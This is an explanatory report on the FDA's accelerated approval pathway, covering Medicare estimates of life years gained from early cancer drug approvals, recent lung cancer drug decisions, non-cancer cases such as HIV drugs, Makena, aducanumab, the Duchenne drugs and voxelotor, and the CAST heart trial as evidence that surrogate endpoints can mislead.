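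The researchers estimated that 178,708 people got early access and gained a total of 76,164 years of life, while Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion. That is about five months per person, at roughly $263,000 per year gained.

Few patients gained close to the average. In the model, 41 of the 90 indications added no survival time, four shortened lives, 35 added up to half a year per patient, and ten added half a year or more. Three approvals accounted for 52,107 of the life years, or 68.4%. They were nivolumab for melanoma (a skin cancer), pembrolizumab for the most common type of lung cancer, and pemetrexed (an older chemotherapy drug) given with pembrolizumab and another chemotherapy drug for lung cancer. The other 87 approvals accounted for 24,057 life years, or about 277 each.

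The three approvals were not independent successes. Nivolumab and pembrolizumab both block PD-1, a protein that tumours exploit to hold off immune cells, and the third approval was for a combination that includes pembrolizumab. More than two-thirds of the gain therefore came from a single biological advance. A study of nine years with no such advance would have found a much worse result, and a study of nine years with two would have found a much better one.

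The results by cancer type show the same concentration. The gain per patient, the last row and some of the cost figures below come from dividing or subtracting the published totals.

| Cancer | Patients with early access | Life years gained | Gain per patient | Added spending | Cost per life year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 21,695 | 34,965 | 1.6 years | $0.9 billion | $26,000 |
| Lung | 30,501 | 22,286 | 0.7 years | $2.0 billion | $90,000 |
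| Multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) | 19,455 | 8,159 | 0.4 years | $3.1 billion | $380,000 |
| Breast | 31,245 | 1,648 | 19 days | $7.4 billion | $4.5 million |
| All others | 75,812 | 9,106 | 6 weeks | $6.7 billion | $740,000 |

Breast cancer drugs accounted for over a third of the spending but only about 2% of the gain. Three of the six breast cancer indications had a proven survival benefit, but those drugs spent much less time in the early-access period, so fewer people received them early.

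### How the model turns trials into life years

These are estimates, because nobody can observe how long the same patients would have lived without the drug. For most drugs, the model uses the median survival in each group of a trial, which is the time by which half the patients have died. It assumes that patients die at a constant rate, so if the median is m months, the share still alive after t months is 0.5^(t/m).

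In an invented example, median survival is 10 months on the old treatment and 15 on the new. After a year, 44% of the first group and 57% of the second would be alive. The gain per patient is the difference between the groups' average survival times, which would be 7.2 months if researchers followed everyone until death. But the study stopped counting at the end of 2022, so someone who started treatment in December 2020 contributes at most 24 months. Over 24 months, the gain is only 2.8 months.

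The cut-off therefore makes the total too low, especially for drugs that keep people alive for a long time. The constant death rate probably does too, because a minority of patients on drugs like nivolumab survive for many years, and a curve fitted to the median misses them. The model also counted no life years for drugs without survival data, although only 6.5% of patients took drugs whose survival benefit was unknown.

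Other choices raise the total. The researchers counted any survival advantage in a trial, even one that could easily be due to chance. When insurance records didn't show which of several similar indications a prescription was for, they assigned it to one with a survival benefit. They also assumed that drugs work as well in Medicare patients, who are older and often have other illnesses, as in trial volunteers. The published range of 71,520 to 80,658 life years reflects uncertainty in the trial data but not in these assumptions.

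An industry-sponsored study from 2024 estimated the gain at 263,000 life years for the United States as a whole. Counting younger patients explains only part of the difference from the Medicare estimate. Medicare patients receive more than half of US cancer diagnoses, so even doubling that estimate gives only about 152,000. Naci and colleagues object that the industry study left out 47% of eligible approvals and took some survival benefits from non-randomized studies. Both studies found a gain, but these objections have merit, particularly the one about missing approvals, because leaving out weaker drugs would raise the average.

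### Can the successes pay for the failures?

Judged by survival alone, early approval did more good than harm in these estimates, with a total gain of 76,164 life years even after counting the four indications where the drugs shortened lives. Melanoma patients gained about 1.6 years each, at a cost far below the $100,000 to $150,000 per year of good health that American analysts often treat as reasonable. Nobody could have been sure in 2012 which of the 90 approvals would matter most. A regulator that required full proof for all of them would have spared many people a useless drug, but some melanoma patients would have died before an effective one was approved.

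Critics can point out that about 48% of patients took a drug for an indication with no survival benefit, and that the model doesn't count the side effects they suffered. At $150,000 per life year, the whole gain is also worth only about $11.4 billion, less than the $20.1 billion that Medicare spent. That shortfall partly reflects drug prices, however. If the added spending had been half as large, the cost would have been about $132,000 per life year with the same evidence and the same patients.

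The favourable reading also assumes that patients would have waited longer for the good drugs without the pathway. The model has them waiting until the date of regular approval, which may exaggerate the delay. When a drug works very well, interim results from a randomized trial can justify regular approval, and patients may join the trial more readily if they can't get the drug elsewhere. The model could also understate the delay, because a small company might run out of money before finishing a trial if it couldn't sell the drug in the meantime. Early approval probably got the best drugs to patients sooner, but by less time than the model estimates.

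The second condition is that failed drugs leave the market. AACR reports that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 for drugs approved between 2013 and 2017. But the share of early-access patients taking a drug for an indication that later failed was still rising, and reached about a quarter in 2020. When Naci and colleagues capped early access at 17 months in their analysis, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per life year fell by about a third, to $178,728. Finishing trials on time, which depends on enforcement, would therefore make early approval considerably better value.

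It would not recover most of the money, though. Of the extra $11.9 billion that Medicare spent on indications without a survival benefit, $2.9 billion went to ones that were later withdrawn and about $0.6 billion to ones still awaiting a decision. More than $8 billion went to drugs that the FDA converted to regular approval even though they didn't lengthen survival. Whether those drugs count as failures depends largely on whether slower tumour growth is valuable in itself.

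### Is slower tumour growth a benefit?

There is a reasonable case for judging cancer drugs by whether they delay tumour growth. A growing lung tumour can cause pain and breathlessness, and growth often means moving on to a harsher treatment. Overall survival can also understate a drug's effect. If patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, they may live nearly as long as those who took it from the start, even if the drug works. In slow-growing cancers, researchers may have to wait many years for enough deaths to compare survival between the groups.

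Doctors usually detect progression by measuring tumours on a scan, and a patient whose tumour has just grown enough to count as progression may feel no different. The drug's side effects, however, can begin in the first week. A drug can therefore delay tumour growth by two months while making the patient feel worse during that time.

Researchers can largely find out whether delaying tumor growth makes patients feel better by asking them, but often don't report the answers. Only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials in the paper by Tibau and colleagues had quality-of-life results when the FDA converted the approval, and 14 of those showed an improvement. Naci and colleagues cite research finding that fewer than 5% of the cancer drugs approved from 2000 to 2020 improved quality of life. If delaying tumor growth usually made patients feel better, more trials should have shown an improvement.

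Cliff sensibly suggests that researchers concentrate on overall survival in fast-killing cancers, such as acute myeloid leukaemia, and collect good quality-of-life data in slower cancers, where later treatments blur the survival comparison. A company could then still win approval for a drug that delays tumour growth, but it would have to show that the delay made a difference to patients' quality of life. Slower growth might also matter as a predictor of longer survival, which researchers can test separately using statistics.

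Some patients with advanced cancer accept uncertainty about whether a drug will prolong life, while others in survey research preferred to wait for evidence that it would. Those who prefer to wait can choose sensibly only if their doctors tell them which kind of approval a drug has and what its trials measured.

### Three decisions in autumn 2026

Three recent FDA decisions on lung cancer drugs show how the agency now handles these questions, though they are too few to establish a trend. Two concerned accelerated approval, while the third, on ivonescimab, appears to have concerned an ordinary application based on a finished Phase 3 trial.

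The first case was Zepzelca, which had been on sale for six years. In June 2020 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for small cell lung cancer, a fast-growing type, in patients whose cancer had grown during or after platinum chemotherapy. The FDA based its decision on how often tumours shrank and how long they stayed smaller. The maker, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, then ran LAGOON, a randomized trial of 724 patients. Attobrah (2026) reports in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* that median survival was 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone, 10.9 months with a lower dose plus the chemotherapy drug irinotecan, and 10.7 months with standard chemotherapy.

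Jazz said in August 2026 that it would ask the FDA to remove the indication, and the agency withdrew it on 30 September. The evidence from 2020 correctly showed that Zepzelca shrank tumours, but it couldn't show whether patients would have done as well on the older drugs. Zepzelca alone caused serious side effects in 35% of patients, against 64% for chemotherapy. Some patients might have chosen it for that reason, but until 2026 they couldn't weigh that benefit against the survival result. The drug remains on sale as maintenance treatment alongside the immunotherapy Tecentriq, a use that a separate Phase 3 trial supports.

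Days before that withdrawal, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo stopped seeking accelerated approval for a new drug for the same disease. The drug, ifinatamab deruxtecan, uses an antibody to carry chemotherapy to tumour cells. According to OncLive's *Ifinatamab Deruxtecan BLA Voluntarily Withdrawn in Previously Treated Extensive-Stage SCLC* (2026), tumours shrank in 48% of the 137 patients who took the chosen dose, and these responses lasted a median of 5.3 months. Side effects associated with death occurred in 11.7%. The FDA had granted the application a faster review in April and was due to decide by 10 October, according to Fidler's *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC* (2026). The companies withdrew the application after the agency indicated that the data weren't enough.

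They now depend on a randomized trial of 540 patients that measures overall survival and should produce its main results around January 2028. If the drug works, people with a disease that often kills within a year will have waited at least 15 months longer for it, but if it doesn't, they will have avoided a repeat of Zepzelca. Doctors in the new trial may also choose Zepzelca as the comparison treatment. LAGOON suggests Zepzelca may be weaker than standard chemotherapy, so the new drug could beat the comparison group a little too easily. An early approval can thus affect the evidence for later drugs, as well as the patients who take the first one.

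On 15 November 2026, the FDA rejected ivonescimab, an antibody that blocks PD-1 and a protein that helps tumours grow blood vessels. Summit Therapeutics had applied to sell it with chemotherapy for lung cancer patients with a particular mutation whose earlier treatment had stopped working. EconoTimes' *Summit Says FDA Rejected Ivonescimab Application Over Survival Evidence* (2026) reports that patients in the main trial, HARMONi, went a median of 6.8 months without progression on ivonescimab and 4.4 months on a placebo, both with chemotherapy. Median survival was 16.8 months against 14.0, but that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for a positive result, because a useless drug would look that good about one time in 35 and the threshold is one in 40.

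The FDA concluded that slower progression alone did not "support a positive benefit-risk profile", according to *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (Gardner, 2026). In a later analysis with more follow-up, the survival difference did pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. But Summit ran that analysis after the planned test had failed, and repeated checks make a chance success more likely. The rejection shouldn't have come as a surprise, because the agency had already told Summit it would need a significant survival benefit, according to an analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *The FDA declined to approve one of biotech's most closely watched cancer* (2026).

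Ivonescimab may still turn out to be a good drug. In September, Gardner reported in *Akeso, Summit cancer drug confirms lung cancer survival benefit* (2026) that patients in a separate trial lived longer on it than on Keytruda (pembrolizumab). About two weeks after the rejection, Summit announced results from another trial, in 603 patients with a different type of lung cancer. Patients given ivonescimab with chemotherapy went 10.4 months without progression, compared with 6.4 months for those given Keytruda with chemotherapy (Nexithon Technologies, *Ivonescimab beat Keytruda by four months, weeks after an FDA rejection*, 2026). The difference in survival was not yet significant. These trials make it more likely that ivonescimab also prolongs life in the patients covered by Summit's application, but those patients have a different form of the disease and had already received other treatment.

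## What became of early approvals for other diseases

Cancer drugs share a few surrogate endpoints, but outside cancer the FDA has had to judge, for almost every disease, whether a new measurement predicts patients' health. Domike, Raju and colleagues (2024), in *Expediting treatments in the 21st century*, counted an average of 5.4 cancers for each surrogate behind the accelerated approvals in cancer, and 1.1 diseases for each surrogate elsewhere. Five well-known cases show how differently these judgments can turn out. People remember them because they went very well or very badly, so only counts of all early approvals can show how often they fail.

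### HIV drugs

By 1992 AIDS was killing more than 30,000 Americans a year, and the few approved drugs slowed it only temporarily. HIV multiplies inside CD4 cells, which coordinate the immune response, and destroys them. Once too few remain, infections that are mild in healthy people can kill. A drug that stopped the virus should therefore keep people alive, and doctors could see within weeks whether it was working by counting CD4 cells or, later, by measuring viral load (the amount of virus in the blood).

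CD4 counts alone did not reliably predict whether an HIV drug would help patients. The FDA gave zalcitabine early approval in June 1992, partly because it raised CD4 counts. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* (Omae, Onishi and colleagues, 2022) lists three confirmatory trials of the drug. One, with 2,495 patients, confirmed a benefit, but the other two, with 1,001 and 1,113 patients, did not. In the European Concorde trial, 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms took the older drug zidovudine either immediately or only once they became ill. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts, but the patients who received it were no more likely to be alive three years later.

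Viral load turned out to be more informative. In 1996 John Mellors and colleagues measured the virus in stored blood from 180 infected men whose health other researchers had followed for years. Of the quarter with the least virus, 8% developed AIDS within five years, compared with 62% of the quarter with the most. This showed that viral load predicted illness, but not that lowering it with a drug would prevent illness. To find out, scientists from companies, universities and government pooled data from treatment trials. According to the FDA's *Guidance for Industry* on HIV drugs, analyses of more than 5,000 patients linked early falls in viral load to a lower risk of the disease getting worse.

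The FDA took this evidence to its outside advisers in July 1997. Their chairman, Scott Hammer, called the data "extraordinarily strong" but wanted companies to keep running trials after approval (Seachrist, BioWorld). Activists also supported the change, though Treatment Action Group complained in *New Drug Dilemmas* that the FDA had not arranged for advisers to hear about earlier surrogates that had failed. This caution was reasonable. *Human immunodeficiency virus type 1 RNA level and CD4 count* (HIV Surrogate Marker Collaborative Group, 2000), a later analysis of 16 randomized trials with 13,045 patients, found that two treatments could have similar short-term effects on the markers but different effects on AIDS and death.

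By then, much stronger drugs had made the question easier. Between December 1995 and March 1996, the FDA gave early approval to the first three protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme that HIV needs to make working copies of itself. In one early trial, the protease inhibitor indinavir plus two older drugs pushed the virus below the level the test could detect in 28 of 31 patients within 24 weeks, compared with none of the 30 patients who took only the two older drugs.

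Proof of clinical benefit came eleven months after indinavir's approval. A trial called ACTG 320 compared the same kind of three-drug combination with two older drugs in 1,156 patients. Its organisers stopped it in February 1997 because 11% of patients on two drugs had developed AIDS or died, compared with 6% of those on three. Deaths of Americans with AIDS fell from about 50,000 in 1995 to about 22,000 in 1997, mostly because of such combinations. About 38,000 died in 1996 alone, so it mattered a great deal that patients could get the drugs a year before the final proof.

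Every HIV drug approved through the pathway later received regular approval. The median wait was about 26 months, based on the dates in the FDA's *Verified Clinical Benefit* list for infectious diseases, and saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor, took less than ten months. The later waits were short partly because the FDA had begun to accept lasting suppression of the virus as proof of clinical benefit. Only 31% of the confirmatory trials for HIV drugs in Omae and colleagues' study used illness or death as a main measure.

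### Makena and preterm birth

Babies born too early are more likely to die or have lasting disabilities, and a woman who has had one premature baby is at high risk of having another. Makena, a weekly injection of a synthetic hormone, was meant to help such women carry their next baby longer.

The evidence for the hormone Makena looked better than for most early approvals. In a randomized trial published in 2003, 36% of the 310 women on the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of the 153 on placebo. The FDA treated a reduction in early births as a surrogate for healthier babies and approved Makena in February 2011. But the trial's planners had expected about 37% of the placebo group to give birth early, which is close to the rate among women who took the drug. The apparent benefit may have arisen because the placebo group had, by chance, unusually many early births.

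The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, enrolled 1,740 women. About 11.0% of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, and serious illness or death was about equally common among babies in the two groups. The manufacturer correctly argued that these women were at lower risk than those in the first trial, where about 31% of the placebo group had given birth before 35 weeks. But if Makena prevented a third of early births, the rate among women taking it in PROLONG should have been nearly 8%, and the results make an effect that large unlikely.

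PROLONG's results arrived in 2019, eight years after approval. Recruitment had been slow because American doctors already prescribed the hormone and few women wanted to risk getting a placebo. Most participants therefore came from Russia and Ukraine. The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020, but the company contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

Makena's early approval gained patients very little, because pharmacies were already mixing the same hormone for about $15 a dose, and Makena launched at $1,500. Women had weekly injections for up to five months, which carried a risk of blood clots and depression and had no demonstrated benefit.

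### Aducanumab and the later Alzheimer's drugs

People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein called amyloid in their brains, and some inherited forms of the disease come from mutations that make the body produce more of it. Researchers therefore hoped that removing amyloid would slow the loss of memory and independence. Aducanumab, an antibody made by Biogen, removed much of the amyloid.

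Biogen tested its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in two Phase 3 trials, each with more than 1,600 patients, and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. With more data, one trial showed 22% slower decline at the high dose, while the other showed no benefit. Ten of the FDA's eleven advisers voted against treating the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. In June 2021, the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval because it removed amyloid, a basis for approval that the advisers had not voted on.

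Three advisers resigned. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that a congressional investigation raised the possibility that the FDA had used the pathway to get around inadequate evidence of clinical benefit. The controversy also helped persuade Congress to tighten the rules in 2022.

Biogen started a confirmatory trial of aducanumab but never finished it. MedPath's *5 accelerated approvals gone wrong* reports that the company dropped the drug in January 2024 to focus on another amyloid antibody, lecanemab. Biogen formally withdrew aducanumab that November. Few patients had taken it, because Medicare would pay for it only in clinical trials. Medicare members who never took it still paid a higher premium for doctors' services. The premium rose by $21.60 a month in 2022, and officials attributed about half of the increase to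 the possible cost of aducanumab, which Biogen had first priced at $56,000 a year.

Lecanemab fared much better. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in January 2023 and was able to grant regular approval six months later because a large trial had already finished. In that trial, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's took lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, the placebo group got worse by 1.66 points and the lecanemab group by 1.21, which is 27% less. If decline was steady, the lecanemab group was about as impaired after 18 months as the placebo group had been after 13. Scans showed brain swelling in about 13% of those on the drug, usually without symptoms.

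The FDA refused accelerated approval to a third antibody, donanemab, in January 2023 because too few patients had taken it for a full year. Its maker, Eli Lilly, then completed a trial of 1,736 people in which donanemab slowed decline by 29% on the same scale, and the FDA granted regular approval in July 2024. About a quarter of patients on the drug had brain swelling, and investigators attributed three deaths to treatment. The refusal delayed access by about 18 months, but patients and doctors had good estimates of both benefit and risk when the drug was approved.

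These trials make amyloid a more credible marker than it was in 2021, and they make it more likely that aducanumab worked a little, though nobody will now find out. But removing amyloid still doesn't reliably predict how much a drug will help. Aducanumab removed it in both of its trials, and patients declined more slowly in only one. A fourth antibody, gantenerumab, removed less amyloid than its maker had hoped and failed in two trials with almost 2,000 people. Pink Sheet's *A Milestone for Accelerated Approval* notes that the FDA was in no hurry to declare amyloid a validated surrogate. Doctors also disagree about whether patients or their families would notice a difference of half a point on the scale.

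### The Duchenne drugs

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy have a faulty gene for dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from damage. Most lose the ability to walk by their early teens and die young. Patients with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease, make a shortened dystrophin that partly works. Sarepta Therapeutics developed eteplirsen to make cells skip the faulty part of the gene, so that Duchenne would become more like Becker.

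The idea was sound, but the effect was tiny. After 48 weeks of treatment, average dystrophin in about a dozen boys had risen from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44%. Nobody knew how much dystrophin a boy needed, and a narrow majority of the FDA's advisers doubted that so little would help. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, overruled her reviewers and approved eteplirsen in September 2016. The FDA approved three similar drugs for other mutations between 2019 and 2021. Golodirsen raised dystrophin to about 1% of normal, casimersen to 1.7% and viltolarsen to 5.9%.

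The confirmatory trials have been slow and disappointing. The one for eteplirsen was due in May 2021, but the drug's benefit was still unconfirmed five years later. In 2024 a trial of viltolarsen in 77 boys failed to show that those on the drug could stand up faster than those on placebo. In November 2025 a trial of golodirsen and casimersen in 225 boys missed its main goal, faster stair climbing. Sarepta blamed disruption from COVID and pointed to small differences in the drugs' favour. In May 2026 all four drugs were on the FDA's *Ongoing* list, neither confirmed nor withdrawn.

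Children have had weekly infusions for years, costing hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, without anyone knowing whether the drugs help. The drugs seem fairly safe. They may still have a small benefit, which a trial of 77 boys could easily miss because the disease progresses slowly and unevenly.

Sarepta's gene therapy, Elevidys, uses a single infusion of a modified virus to carry a gene for micro-dystrophin, a much shorter version of dystrophin, into muscle cells. The FDA treated micro-dystrophin as a surrogate for better movement and gave Elevidys accelerated approval in June 2023 for children aged four and five who could walk. It cost $3.2 million per patient.

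Results from the confirmatory trial came within months. On a 34-point scale of movement, 63 boys who received Elevidys improved by 2.6 points in a year, and 62 on placebo improved by 1.9. Chance could easily explain the difference. Muscle samples contained roughly a third as much micro-dystrophin as healthy muscle contains dystrophin, so the therapy had reached its target. Some secondary measures, including how fast boys got up from the floor, looked better. Peter Marks, who headed the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, relied on these measures and overruled his reviewers. In June 2024 the agency granted regular approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not.

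The FDA's *Verified Clinical Benefit* list for neurological and other disorders includes Elevidys, even though its confirmatory trial missed its main goal. Ramachandran cites the therapy as an example of the FDA's leniency after failed trials. Later follow-up can't easily show whether Elevidys works, because the boys on placebo received it after a year, leaving no untreated group for comparison.

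In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys. An eight-year-old in Brazil also died, though doctors judged that death unrelated to the treatment. Sarepta briefly stopped all shipments at the FDA's request, and the agency later added its most serious warning to the label. In January 2026 the FDA ended the approval for patients who can't walk, according to its *Withdrawn* list. Elevidys remains available for patients who can walk, although sales were falling by July, according to Fidler's *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (2026).

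Withdrawing approval can't help patients who have already had the infusion. They can't stop a gene therapy the way they could stop taking a pill, and if a better one arrives that is delivered by the same kind of virus, their immune systems will probably attack it. The FDA now seems more sceptical of micro-dystrophin as a marker. In an opinion column, *FDA Should Demand Proof, Not Just Protein, for Duchenne*, Lee (2026) describes the agency as demanding evidence that the protein predicts clinical benefit.

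### Voxelotor and sickle cell disease

In sickle cell disease, haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells) sticks together after it releases oxygen. The cells bend into a sickle shape, break easily and block blood vessels, which causes severe pain, strokes and early death. Voxelotor makes haemoglobin hold on to oxygen longer, so fewer cells sickle and break.

In a randomized trial of voxelotor in 274 patients with sickle cell disease, haemoglobin rose by more than one gram per decilitre within 24 weeks in 51% of those on the higher dose, compared with 7% on placebo. The FDA gave the drug accelerated approval in November 2019, although patients taking it had not had clearly fewer episodes of severe pain. Some scientists had also warned that voxelotor makes haemoglobin hold on to oxygen and may therefore reduce how much reaches the body, so the rise in haemoglobin could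 overstate the benefit.

The FDA asked the company to confirm the benefit in about 224 children by measuring how fast blood flowed through their brains. Fast flow signals a higher risk of stroke, so this was a more relevant measure than haemoglobin, but still a surrogate. Most importantly, by mid-2024, eight children on voxelotor had died, compared with two on placebo, and eight more patients had died in a separate study of people with leg ulcers.

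These numbers alone don't prove that voxelotor killed anyone. If the drug had no effect on deaths, ten deaths would still split eight to two or more unevenly about one time in nine. Infections, including malaria, caused some of the deaths, so the risk may have been lower for American patients. But Pfizer, which had bought the drug's developer, also saw more pain crises among people taking voxelotor. In September 2024 the company withdrew the drug worldwide, saying that its benefits no longer outweighed its risks.

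The answer on voxelotor took nearly five years, during which the FDA extended the approval to children as young as four. Some patients who felt better on the drug lost access to it almost immediately. The drug improved other patients' blood tests but may have caused them more pain or more serious harm.

### Why the HIV drugs did better

| Drug | Link between marker and health | Effect on the marker | Wait for results on patients' health |
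|---|---|---|---|
| Indinavir (HIV) | Virus destroys the cells that prevent fatal infections | Virus undetectable in 90%, in combination | 11 months |
| Makena | Babies born later are usually healthier | A third fewer early births, in one trial | 8 years |
| Aducanumab | Disputed | Large fall in amyloid | Confirmatory trial abandoned |
| Eteplirsen | Protein is essential, but the amount needed is unknown | Rise of 0.3% of the normal level | None after more than 9 years |
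| Voxelotor | Disputed, because the drug changes how haemoglobin works | Clear rise in half of patients | Nearly 5 years |

The HIV drugs had a very large effect on a marker directly linked to the illness, and they were quickly proven to work. No other drug in the table met all three conditions. Voxelotor had a large effect on haemoglobin, but the increase did not mean patients were healthier. Makena was judged on a credible marker, early births, but the fall in them was probably not real. Elevidys was tested quickly, but the FDA gave it regular approval despite the disappointing result.

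How quickly a trial can show that a drug works depends partly on the disease. People with advanced AIDS fell ill so fast that a trial could detect a benefit within a year, whereas Duchenne progresses over many years. But companies and regulators also control some of the delay. Lecanemab's confirmatory trial had finished before the drug's early approval, while Makena's, called PROLONG, was still recruiting when the drug went on sale.

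Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other experts, who also thought that a large effect on the surrogate predicted success. They were wary of companies that turned to accelerated approval as a "salvage option" after failing to show enough benefit for regular approval. Aducanumab fits that description. There were only 15 respondents, but their view of large effects agrees with the cancer record, where drugs with "breakthrough" status were less likely to leave the market.

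Better drug design would have solved only some of these problems. Aducanumab removed amyloid and voxelotor raised haemoglobin, as their designers intended. A safer or stronger molecule from an AI system would have left the same doubt about whether changing these markers helps patients. A better molecule might have helped more with eteplirsen, which barely raised dystrophin. But a larger increase might not have been enough, because Elevidys led boys' muscles to make far more of a related protein and their movement did not clearly improve.

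### How often early approvals fail outside cancer

Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, complain that critics rely on a few examples and urge lawmakers to consider the whole record. They work for Amgen, a drug company that benefits from the pathway, but they are right that famous cases are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. Two studies cover the non-cancer approvals. Omae and colleagues took 57 indications approved from 1992 to May 2018 and followed them until January 2022. Liu, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory and Clinical Outcomes of Nononcology Accelerated Approvals*, examined 50 products approved from 2013 to 2024. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025) summarises their results. The approval periods overlap,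 so some drugs appear in both counts.

| Group | Approved early | Regular approval | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV drugs, 1992–2018 | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Other non-cancer indications, 1992–2018 | 34 | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| All non-cancer products, 2013–2024 | 50 | 19 | 3 | 28 |

In the older record, 75% of indications reached regular approval, but the figure falls to 59% without the HIV drugs. The FDA also settled the HIV approvals sooner. Domike and colleagues found that within five years it had converted or withdrawn 93% of its early approvals for HIV drugs, 61% of those for cancer and 31% of the rest.

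Withdrawals are a poor measure of failure. Three of the four in the older group had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness. The FDA withdrew only one indication because of a failed trial, an antibiotic for resistant infections, and took more than 11 years to do so. But eight of the 57 indications, or 14%, had at least one confirmatory trial that did not verify a benefit, though three of those eight won regular approval with the help of another, successful trial. The share of drugs that had trouble proving a benefit is probably higher than 14%, since a fifth of the required trials had not met the FDA's requirements.

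Regular approval is no better a measure of success here than in cancer. Of the 19 newer products that received it, ten did so on surrogate measures, and seven relied on the same endpoint as their early approval. Nine of the 22 products with a final decision (41%) therefore got regular approval based on clinical outcomes. That is close to the 43% of cancer indications with a demonstrated benefit, but the two figures aren't quite comparable, because the cancer figure includes unresolved approvals and counts only longer survival or better quality of life. In addition, twelve of the 50 non-cancer products were vaccines, and a good antibody response may predict clinical benefit much more reliably than a small increase in dystrophin does.

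The evidence at approval was often stronger outside cancer. Omae and colleagues found that 90% of the early non-cancer trials were randomized, while most of the cancer drugs' pivotal trials had no comparison group. They think this helps explain why fewer non-cancer indications had left the market. About a third of the pivotal trials in the newer group had clinical outcomes among their main measures, but Ian Liu told Craven (2025), in *Study*, that those results were probably too weak to support regular approval.

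The number of withdrawals has risen since these studies. The FDA's list for blood, neurological and other non-infectious disorders contains seven withdrawn indications from the pathway's whole history, five of which left the market between April 2023 and January 2026. The list omits some withdrawals. In May 2026, 20 months after Pfizer withdrew voxelotor worldwide, the FDA still listed the drug among its ongoing approvals, with a confirmatory trial due that September.

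## Checking whether a surrogate endpoint can be trusted

Voxelotor may have harmed patients even though it improved their blood test results. No check can rule out this outcome, but researchers can test how well a surrogate endpoint has predicted the effects of earlier drugs. A heart trial from the late 1980s shows why they should do this even when most doctors already trust the surrogate.

### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

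After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and people who have them often are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats well, so many doctors expected them to save lives. The FDA had approved the drugs for life-threatening rhythms and for some milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also prescribed them widely for extra beats that seemed harmless. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs, according to manufacturers' estimates quoted in Maloney's *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989).

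The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats prevented deaths. Doctors first tried each patient on encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, and counted the extra beats with a portable monitor. Only the 75% whose extra beats the drugs suppressed entered the randomized part, so the marker had already improved in all of them. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), and the organisers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A follow-up trial of moricizine also ended early because too many patients died, according to *Wide Spectrum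 of Flecainide Toxicity*.

Individual doctors could hardly have noticed the harm. At those death rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would see on average 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were equally common in the two groups, so doctors couldn't have spotted the harm from those either.

The likely explanation is that the drugs prevented most of the extra beats but made the remaining ones more dangerous. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* (Lavalle, Trivigno and colleagues, 2021) explains that serious rhythm disturbances usually begin when an extra beat reaches heart muscle with two routes that conduct electricity at different speeds. The signal can go down one route, return by the other and keep circling. Flecainide slows electrical signals. In muscle that is short of oxygen, this can make such a circuit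 easier to start, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026). The drug also weakens the heartbeat, which may be why more of the treated patients died of shock after another heart attack.

Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors later applied the result too broadly. Most participants had joined within a month of a heart attack, and many had never been treated to reopen their blocked arteries. Flecainide is still useful for other rhythm disorders in people with healthier hearts.

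### Predicting patients and predicting treatments

Doctors knew that patients with fewer extra heartbeats lived longer, and inferred that a drug that reduced these beats would lengthen life. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) separates these two claims. A marker has patient-level surrogacy if patients with better readings do better. It has trial-level surrogacy if a treatment's effect on the marker predicts its effect on patients' health. Researchers can establish patient-level surrogacy by following any group of patients, but they need several randomized trials to establish trial-level surrogacy.

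CAST shows that patient-level evidence can mislead. The investigators later found that patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about a 40% lower risk of dying from a rhythm disturbance than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. The patients who responded were at lower risk to begin with, and the drugs raised their risk. In a trial without a control group, the difference between responders and non-responders would have looked like evidence that the drugs worked.

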